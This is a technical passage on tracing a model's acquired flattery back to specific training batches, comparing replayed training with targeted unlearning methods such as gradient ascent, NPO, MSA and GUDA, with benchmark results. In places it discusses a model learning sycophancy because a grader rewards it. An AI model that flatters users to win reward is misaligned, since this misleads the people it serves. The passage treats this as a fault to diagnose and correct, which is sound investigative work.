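Replaying the training of a model that uses tools requires working copies of those tools. In Miles, every coding task starts in a fresh sandbox, an isolated environment built from a stored image, and a test program grades the result. A developer can archive the image and the test program. A live web search is harder to preserve. The replay can reuse logged results when the changed model makes the same query, but it needs a substitute for the search when the query is new. If the grader is a model, the developer must keep every version used during training.

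User reactions are the hardest part of the data to replace. Cursor, for example, trains Composer on its users' reactions, and nobody knows how those users would have reacted to different answers. The investigator can keep the logged reaction wherever the changed model gives the same answer. Where the answer differs, the investigator can leave it out, which biases the data toward cases the batch didn't affect, or predict the reaction with a model of the users. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) trained an agent with a simulated user and kept the simulator frozen so that changes in it could not affect the comparison. A replay should also keep its simulator frozen. It also needs a second regenerated run that includes the suspect batch and uses the same simulator, because using a simulator may itself change the model's behavior.

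If no people or outside services are involved, a stricter check is to regenerate the data with nothing removed, which should reproduce every logged response token for token. If it doesn't, the first token that differs shows where to look for a missing setting.

### Repeatable generation in SGLang and verl

A model's output can change with the number of requests it processes together, as it did for the Emu3.5 images. This is a particular problem for a regenerated replay, because the changed model's responses have different lengths, which changes how requests are grouped. Without a fix, even responses that the suspect batch did not affect could change.

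SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, has a deterministic mode that prevents the same prompt from giving different outputs. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports a test in which one prompt gave as many as 18 different outputs in 50 trials without this mode and one output with it. Deterministic generation took 34% longer on average with the two faster attention programs, and most slowdowns were between 25% and 45%. With SGLang and slime, a reinforcement-learning program, two training runs of an eight-billion-weight model produced identical training curves. At the time, LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

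The mode's first release did not support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, but SGLang's current documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, includes an example for one. Every request uses seed 42 by default, so to get different responses to the same prompt, a training program must give each request its own seed, and the log must record those seeds.

vLLM, a similar program, offers the same protection, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists tests on models as large as DeepSeek-V3, though the feature is still in beta. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* has a different goal, the exact agreement between generator and trainer that Zhu and colleagues also sought. This made reinforcement learning 2.4 times slower on a model with 1.7 billion weights. Replay doesn't strictly need such agreement, because two programs can disagree with each other and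 still each repeat their own results exactly.

The reinforcement-learning library verl has a deterministic mode meant to make the whole process repeatable. In *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* (last updated June 2026), Hu, Huang and colleagues explain that two runs with identical settings normally give different reward curves. The deterministic mode fixes the kernels, the seeds, the order of requests and the choice of server. It lowers throughput by 10–30%, and by much more when a reward model grades the responses, because that model must then handle them one at a time. They advise against using the mode for production training. It works only when vLLM generates the responses, so developers who use SGLang through verl can't rely on it.

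The most serious limit is that verl's mode does not cover multi-turn conversations in which the model uses tools. Hu and colleagues consider this inherent, because tools take varying amounts of time and so requests reach vLLM in a different order. This may be too pessimistic, since vLLM's protection is meant to make each output independent of request order. However, verl computes a request's seed partly from the copy of the model that handles it. Giving each turn its own logged seed might solve much of the problem, provided the tools return the same answers. Until someone demonstrates this, exact regeneration is realistic mainly for single-turn tasks with automatic graders.

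### Choosing between the replays

A frozen-log replay shows whether the model would still have misbehaved if it had trained on the same later data without the batch. This is useful to a developer who plans to repair the model by retraining it on stored data. A regenerated replay shows whether the problem would have arisen if the batch had never been used, so it is better for explaining an incident or deciding whether to collect similar data again.

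The frozen-log replay takes less compute because it doesn't generate any responses. In the Miles example, 32 of the 64 GPUs only generated responses, so a frozen-log replay would not need them. This replay is a sensible first test if most of the later data came from outside the model. If the model wrote most of the later data, a frozen-log replay that finds no effect is only weak evidence that the batch didn't start the problem, and the investigator should run both kinds of replay.

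| Bad behavior after frozen-log replay | Bad behavior after regenerated replay | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gone | Gone | The later data were not enough to cause the behavior without the batch |
| Remains | Gone | The batch led the model to generate data that now sustain the behavior |
| Gone | Remains | The changed model finds another way to the behavior when it generates its own data |
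| Remains | Remains | The behavior did not depend on the batch |

In the second case, deleting the suspect batch and retraining on everything else would not fix the model. The developer would also have to remove or regenerate the later data. The third case could occur if the grader rewards flattery, because the model may learn to flatter again without the batch. The developer would then need to correct the grader.

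## Targeted unlearning as a cheaper estimate

Targeted unlearning changes a trained model to approximate one never trained on chosen data, without repeating the later training. An investigator can unlearn the suspect batch, compare the model's behavior before and after, and use the difference to estimate the result of a removal replay. Many methods need little more than a pass over the suspect data. In the daily-update example, unlearning day 300 might take about 8 GPU-hours, compared with 520 for the replay.

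Let b be a measure of the behavior, θ the original model, θ₋ the counterfactual model and θᵤ the unlearned one. The error of the estimate is

$$\underbrace{\big[b(\theta)-b(\theta_u)\big]}_{\text{estimate}} - \underbrace{\big[b(\theta)-b(\theta_-)\big]}_{\text{replay}} = b(\theta_-)-b(\theta_u).$$

The estimated and true effects are both measured against the original model, so the error in the estimate is the difference between the unlearned and counterfactual models on that behavior. Xue and colleagues distinguish methods that approximate the retrained model's weights from those that approximate its behavior. For attribution, approximating the behavior is enough.

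*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) applied this idea to whole datasets. Its method, UnTrac, unlearns each training dataset in turn and measures how the model's performance on a test set changes. A faster variant unlearns the test set once and checks which training datasets the model then performs worse on. Both traced influence more accurately than earlier methods, but the faster one was sensitive to the batch size, the learning rate and the number of steps.

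Attribution needs data-level unlearning, which makes a model behave as if it had never trained on certain examples. Much research on unlearning has a different goal. *Revisiting the Past* (2025), by Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, distinguishes data-level unlearning from concept-level unlearning, which stops a model from producing anything about a topic. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) likewise argues that researchers use one word for two problems and should state which one they are solving. A concept-level method that stops a model from flattering anyone would make every batch of flattering examples appear to have contributed to the flattery, including batches that had no effect.

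### Reversing the suspect updates

The simplest method, amnesiac unlearning, records how much each suspect step changed the weights and later subtracts those changes:

$$\theta_u = \theta - \sum_{t \in \text{suspect steps}} (\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t).$$

This ignores how later steps changed the batch's effect, so in the earlier one-weight model it gives a final weight of 1.375 instead of the replay's 3.25. Abdullah X proposes using a record of bit changes to undo every step back to the suspect one, which avoids this problem but also discards the later training.

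Gradient ascent needs no record of the original steps. It runs training in reverse on the suspect data, raising their loss instead of lowering it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta; \text{suspect data}).$$

In the one-weight model, each such step moves the weight away from 10. With a learning rate of ½, one step takes the final weight from 5.125 to about 2.69 and a second takes it to −0.97. Nothing makes it stop at 3.25. The estimate also depends on the suspect's position in the original run, and in the wrong way:

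| Position of the 10 | Final weight | True effect | Estimate from one ascent step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.875 | 0.625 | 3.06 |
| Third | 5.125 | 1.875 | 2.44 |
| Last | 6.625 | 3.375 | 1.69 |

The counterfactual weight is 3.25 in all three cases. Ascent ranks the three positions in the reverse of their true order, because a model that has just trained on an example fits it well and so has a small gradient on it.

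Large models show a similar pattern. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on the same four datasets in four orders, then unlearned the safety dataset, which had taught the models to refuse harmful requests. In an eight-billion-weight Llama model, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of refusals by 14.9 when the safety data had come first and by 2.9 when it had come last. Unlearning was slowest when the safety data had come last in all five models they tested, both with gradient ascent and with the gentler method described below. An investigator who unlearned each batch for the same number of steps could therefore conclude that recent data mattered least.

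They also prove, for a linear model, that two models trained on the same data in different orders move apart exponentially during gradient ascent. If Δθ₀ is the difference between their weights at the start, then after t steps it is

$$\Delta\theta_t = \Big(I + \tfrac{2\eta}{k} X^{\top}X\Big)^{t}\,\Delta\theta_0,$$

where X holds the k examples to forget. Both models cannot stay close to a single retrained target, so no method that looks only at the suspect data can be right for every training history. The result does not cover methods that also use the remaining data.

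Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a gentler form of gradient ascent. For a suspect response y to a prompt x, it minimizes

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1+\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{orig}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^{\beta}\right),$$

where π gives the probability of the response under the current and the original model, and β sets how soon the method eases off. With β = 1, the push falls to about 2% of its initial strength once the response is a hundred times less likely than before. This makes it harder to wreck the model. But the method eases off relative to the original model, which trained on the batch, so it has no way to recognize the level that a model without the batch would have reached. According to *TULIP* (2026), a variant called SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of the response, and another method, GradDiff, combines gradient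 ascent with ordinary training on data to be kept.

### Correcting for curvature

A third approach uses the curvature of the loss to calculate where the weights would settle without the suspect data:

$$\theta_u = \theta + H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(\theta; \text{suspect data}).$$

H is the curvature of the total loss on the remaining data. Suppose the one-weight model had trained until its total loss on all four points was at its minimum, where the weight equals their average, 5. The gradient on the suspect point is 5 − 10 = −5 and H is 3 for the other three points, so the correction gives 5 − 5/3 = 3.33, which is exactly the average of 2, 4 and 4.

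Real training stops before it reaches such a minimum. From the actual final weight, 5.125, the correction gives 3.5, while the replay gives 3.25. This is the best of the simple estimates so far, though an example with one weight and a perfectly regular loss makes the method look better than it is. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) point out in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* that such corrections are exact only at the minimum, and that guarantees based on them can become meaningless away from it. In a language model, H would also have too many entries to store, so Abdullah X proposes a rough approximation of it in the first version of the study.

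That version follows the correction with a short period of training on the remaining data to repair any damage. This causes error in attribution because the counterfactual model never had the extra training. One more pass over 2, 4 and 4 would move the corrected weight from 3.5 to 3.69, further from the counterfactual model's weight. An investigator can reduce this error by giving the original model the same extra training before comparing the two models.

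### MSA and the use of old checkpoints

Rezaei and colleagues start from a checkpoint saved before the model saw the suspect data. Their method, Model State Arithmetic (MSA), works as follows:

1. Load the old checkpoint, with weights θ₀.
2. Fine-tune it on the suspect data, which gives θ₁. The difference θ₁ − θ₀ is the forget vector.
3. If there are data to protect, fine-tune the same checkpoint on an equally large sample of them, which gives θ₂.
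4. Apply both differences to the final model.

$$\theta_u = \theta - \alpha(\theta_1-\theta_0) + \beta(\theta_2-\theta_0)$$

The numbers α and β set the size of each change. An older method, the task vector, computes the forget vector from the final model instead. Rezaei and colleagues suspect that this works less well because the final model has already learned from the data, so training it further on the same data gives a noisy estimate of the data's original effect.

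In the one-weight model, the checkpoint before the suspect batch is 2.5 and the forget vector is 3.75. MSA gives the right answer, 3.25, if α is ½. If α is 1, it makes the same error as amnesiac unlearning. When the suspect batch is a whole update and checkpoints exist on both sides of it, the difference between them is a forget vector that requires no further training. MSA is then a scaled version of amnesiac unlearning, and its accuracy depends heavily on the choice of α.

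The test most like an investigation used RESTOR, a benchmark in which a model is trained on false statements about well-known subjects and then answers 1,051 questions about those subjects. Comparing this model with an ideal one that never saw the false statements shows how much harm they did. The table gives estimates of that harm in percentage points, calculated from the reported accuracies.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
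|---|---|---|
| True effect of the false statements | −20.5 | −12.2 |
| MSA, checkpoint just before them | −19.6 | −10.2 |
| Task vector | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| NPO | −4.1 | +2.9 |
| GradDiff | +18.2 | +16.3 |

MSA recovered 96% of the effect on Llama and 84% on OLMo. GradDiff damaged the models so badly that someone using it for attribution would have concluded that training on falsehoods made the models more accurate. The comparison strongly favors MSA, though falsehoods about specific subjects probably change the weights in a more distinctive way than a habit such as flattery does.

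The results are less impressive on TOFU, the questions about fictitious authors. Rezaei and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each of the unlearned model's answers was closest to the ideal model's answer, the true answer or one of several wrong answers. Using the checkpoint from just before the TOFU training, MSA avoided the true answer on 84% of questions about the forgotten authors but matched the ideal model on only 42%. RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal representations of the forgotten material, avoided the true answer on 92% but matched the ideal model on only 8%, often because it refused to answer. Avoiding the true answer is enough to do well on ordinary unlearning tests, but attribution requires matching the ideal model. That standard may be too strict, because a model that wasn't trained on an author has to invent an answer, and two models retrained with different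 seeds would probably invent different ones.

MSA can use an old checkpoint, but a very old one works less well. OLMo had trained on about 4 trillion tokens before it saw the RESTOR data. With a checkpoint from 500 billion tokens, MSA recovered 66% of the effect, compared with 84% for the latest checkpoint. On TOFU, the model kept its knowledge of the other authors on only 64% of questions with the oldest checkpoint, instead of 82%. Checkpoints from about 3.7 and 3.9 trillion tokens did about as well as the latest one, so a developer who saves checkpoints weekly should lose little from a checkpoint's age.

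In most of these tests, the data to forget came at the very end of training, but an investigator usually suspects older data. In one experiment, Rezaei and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion weights on TOFU and then on about 20 million tokens of web text. MSA avoided the true answers on 83% of questions, as did the ideal model. When they computed the forget vector from a checkpoint saved after the TOFU training, the figure fell to 73%, and a statistical test easily distinguished the result from the ideal model's. The match with the ideal model at 83% is encouraging, but 20 million tokens of unrelated text is far less training than months of updates that build on the suspect batch.

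MSA also leaves all later training data unchanged. At best it estimates the result of a frozen-log replay, so it will miss much of a batch's effect if the model later generated its own training data.

### GUDA and attribution in image models

Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, designed an unlearning method specifically for attribution and checked it against retraining. They worked with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. For a generated image x, the influence of a group k of training images is

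$$\text{GUDA}_k(x) = \text{ELBO}(x;\theta) - \text{ELBO}(x;\theta_{-k}),$$

where θ₋ₖ is the model after unlearning that group. The ELBO is a standard lower bound on the log-probability a model gives to an image, so a high score means the model explains the image less well without the group.

The unlearning step trains the model to restore each noisy image from the forgotten group to a mixture of similar images from the other groups, instead of using gradient ascent. In theory, a complete version of this objective is equivalent to training on the other groups alone, so its target is the counterfactual model. The practical version uses only the nearest images and drops a correction term. A second term in the loss keeps the model's behavior on the other groups close to the original.

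The test of GUDA used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ten models that were each trained without one of the classes. For each of 2,048 generated images, the test compared the class that each method ranked as most influential with the class identified by retraining.

| Method | Same top class as retraining | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 2 hours |
| GUDA with a different unlearning method | 61.9% | 1.6 hours |
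| Best gradient-based estimate | 71.6% | 35 hours |
| Similarity between images | 66.2% | Seconds |
| Retraining | – | 208 hours |

GUDA's main advantage here is speed, since it is only about one percentage point more accurate than the gradient-based estimate. Replacing the unlearning method lowered GUDA's accuracy by more than ten points, making it less accurate than picking the class with the most similar images.

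A harder test used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and 16 artistic styles. GUDA picked the same most influential style as retraining for 45.6% of images, compared with 33.8% for image similarity and about 6% for a random guess. It was only about five times faster than retraining here, because the comparison models were fine-tuned from an existing model. Like UnTrac's faster variant, an earlier method unlearned the generated image and looked for training data on which the model then performed worse. It picked the right style 4.7% of the time, which is no better than chance.

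These results support using unlearning to choose which batches to replay, but they are weaker evidence that it can measure a batch's effect. The comparisons concern rankings, and even GUDA's full rankings had a correlation of only about 0.25 with those from retraining. An investigator with one suspect batch has nothing to rank and needs to know how much of the flattery that batch caused.

### Suppressed behavior and leftover knowledge

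An unlearned model can stop showing a behavior on familiar prompts without losing what produced it. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning for language models, concludes that gradient ascent teaches the model to treat the forgotten data as a trigger for different behavior rather than truly removing the knowledge. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) recovered much of the supposedly lost knowledge by emphasizing keywords in the prompt. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) found such knowledge in the models' internal representations, and *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) notes that a model can often work out a forgotten fact from related ones.

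Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested how easily forgetting can be reversed. One variant of gradient ascent lowered the language model Yi-6B's accuracy on the forgotten data from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. Fine-tuning once on those data brought it back to about 77%. This alone doesn't show that the model had kept the knowledge, because the same fine-tuning would also teach a model that had never seen the data. Xu and colleagues also found that accuracy recovered, though more slowly, after training on unrelated text, which is stronger evidence that the knowledge was still there.

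In *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared unlearned models with retrained ones. They added deliberately mislabeled texts to the training data, such as an enthusiastic film review marked as negative. A model is unlikely to predict such a label unless it trained on it, so these texts reveal traces of training that ordinary examples hide. From a model's outputs, they correctly identified more than 70% of the unlearned texts while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.1% of the texts it had never seen. The unlearned models therefore differed detectably from retrained ones on the unlearned texts, though the difference may be small.

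Suppression can cause attribution errors in both directions. If the test prompts resemble the suspect data, the behavior disappears and the batch gets too much blame. If the prompts are worded differently, the behavior remains and the batch looks harmless.

The study closest to a removal replay found that unlearning can remove both too much and too little. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught invented facts to nine open language models with up to 1.7 billion weights. They repeated the same training without the facts to be forgotten and compared the result with 820 unlearned models. On the phrasings used in unlearning, gradient ascent and NPO made the facts far less probable than in a model never trained on them. On new phrasings, many unlearned models still retained the facts. Even those that a common test rated as adequate had a loss 2.82 lower than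 a model never trained on the facts, which means a probability about 17 times as high.

Their replays were not bit-exact, so they repeated some of them to see how much the results varied by chance. Of the 820 unlearned models, 322 passed their screening test for leftover knowledge, but only 28% of those 322 were as close to the never-learned level as one replay was to another. So about one in nine of the unlearned models could have stood in for a replay, even on the facts it was supposed to forget.

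MSA can also overshoot. On MUSE-Books, a benchmark for forgetting whole books, a privacy score is −100 for the fully trained model and 0 for the ideal one. MSA scored about +15 with the latest checkpoint and +56 and +74 with the two oldest. An investigator relying on such results would overestimate the batch's effect.

### Collateral damage and copies

Unlearning can also change a behavior by damaging the model's general abilities. For example, a model that can no longer follow a conversation may flatter users less, regardless of which data it unlearned.

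*What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) introduces CleanSlate, a benchmark that tests whether unlearning can stop a model from reciting 50 chosen songs and books without affecting its ability to recite others or answer questions about them. When the researchers used the exact test passages for unlearning with SimNPO, six models lost 99% of their recitations of the chosen works but also 86% of their recitations of other works. Llama 3.1 8B's score on a set of reasoning tasks fell by 37.6 percentage points.

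In another test, Jha and colleagues searched a training corpus for passages that matched the chosen works and applied three unlearning methods to those passages. On average across three models, recitation of the chosen works fell by 10.5% with SimNPO, 32.8% with RMU and 98.2% with UNDIAL, a method that trains the model on adjusted versions of its own predictions. An investigator who treated these figures as the influence of the passages would have reached an answer that depended mostly on the unlearning method.

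CleanSlate also shows how widely one text can spread. Lines from the song "Never Gonna Give You Up" appeared in at least 147 documents in one training corpus. They also appeared elsewhere on the web, in a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a restaurant review. A newer song shared lines with older text because it quoted a poem from 1910. Searching for copies of the song would miss many of these sources.

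Copies of a text affect unlearning and replay differently. Suppose the suspect batch contains one of 50 copies. A removal replay leaves the other 49 in place, so the model can probably still recite the text, and the batch's effect is close to zero. Gradient ascent on that one copy makes the text less likely regardless of where the model learned it, so the estimate attributes the effect of all 50 copies to the batch. Paraphrases can cause the opposite error, since unlearning one wording may leave the others intact. The investigator should treat near-duplicates the same way in the unlearning and in any replay.

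### Calibrating against replay

Published benchmarks can't show how accurate a method will be for a particular model and behavior, so the investigator has to calibrate it on cases with a known answer. Removing a recent batch takes the least compute to replay. In the example of daily updates, ten replays that each leave out one of days 355 to 364 take 8 + 16 + … + 80 = 440 GPU-hours in total, less than the single replay for day 300. The investigator then unlearns the same ten batches and compares the estimates with the replayed effects.

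Most of those batches will hardly affect flattery, so they mainly show how often the method raises false alarms. To test whether it can measure a real effect, the developer can add flattering examples to a copy of the update of day 355, train that copy through day 365, and unlearn the additions. The existing model never had those examples, so it is the counterfactual. This takes 88 GPU-hours for the extra training and no replay, provided the added examples don't disturb the rest of the log.

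A check that takes even less compute is to unlearn flattering examples that the model never trained on. Their true effect is zero because they are not in the training log. If unlearning them reduces flattery as much as unlearning the suspect batch does, the method is suppressing flattery in general and does not measure the batch's effect. Yang and Yeung use never-learned facts as controls for a similar reason. In a final set of tests covering 45 cases, their screen rejected the model that had learned the facts every time and accepted the replayed model 44 times.

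Harmless batches from the log make a useful second set of controls, because unlearning them shows how much damage the method does to any model. With one suspect batch and n controls, the suspect has a 1/(n + 1) chance of showing the largest change by luck, so reaching the usual 5% threshold takes at least 19 controls. Unlearning 19 control batches at 8 GPU-hours each would take 152 GPU-hours, while 19 control replays from around day 300 would take nearly 10,000.

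The investigator should fix the settings before unlearning the suspect batch. With MSA, for example, they can use the calibration batches to find the α that best reproduces the replayed effects. The right α probably depends on the batch's age, since in the one-weight model it halves with every later step. An α fitted to last week's data may therefore be wrong for day 300, so the calibration should include at least one or two older batches if possible. Batches also differ for reasons other than age. In experiments on a simple model, Benarroch and colleagues found that the random noise needed to hide the removal of one example varied about tenfold between examples.

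For urgent deletion requests, the first version of Abdullah X's study proposes a system that applies the curvature correction, trains the model briefly on the remaining data, and tests it for leaked information and lost abilities. If the model fails any test, the system runs an exact replay. The study tested only the replay, not the correction.

Its results do show a problem with fixed pass marks. One test measures how well an attacker can tell forgotten examples from unseen ones, with 0.5 being chance level. A tiny model retrained without the forgotten data scored 0.411, which was outside the accepted range. Yang and Yeung had the same problem when they set fixed limits for leftover knowledge and damage. Their replayed models passed in only one of 45 cases. Pass marks should therefore come from the scores of replayed models.

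For attribution, the investigator should use the calibration errors to decide when a replay is needed. Suppose that on the calibration batches, unlearning gave effects about twice as large as replay did, and that halving them typically brought them within 3 points of the replayed effects. An estimate of 30 points for the suspect batch then suggests a real effect of about 15, which is enough to justify quarantining similar data while a replay runs. An estimate of 6 suggests a real effect of about 3, which is within the typical error, so only a replay can show whether the batch had any effect. The investigator should also run a replay if the controls changed almost as much, if unrelated abilities fell, or if two unlearning methods disagree.

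Unlearning is most useful when many batches are under suspicion. Unlearning all 365 daily updates with MSA would take up to about 5,800 GPU-hours, including the fine-tuning on data to protect, compared with 531,440 for replaying the run without each one in turn. MAGIC's derivative-based estimates would take about 8,800 to 14,600 GPU-hours for each behavior, whereas the investigator can test an unlearned model for any number of behaviors. Follow-up replays are worth running for a few low-scoring batches as well as the highest-scoring ones, because otherwise the investigator wouldn't find out if the method had missed the batch responsible.
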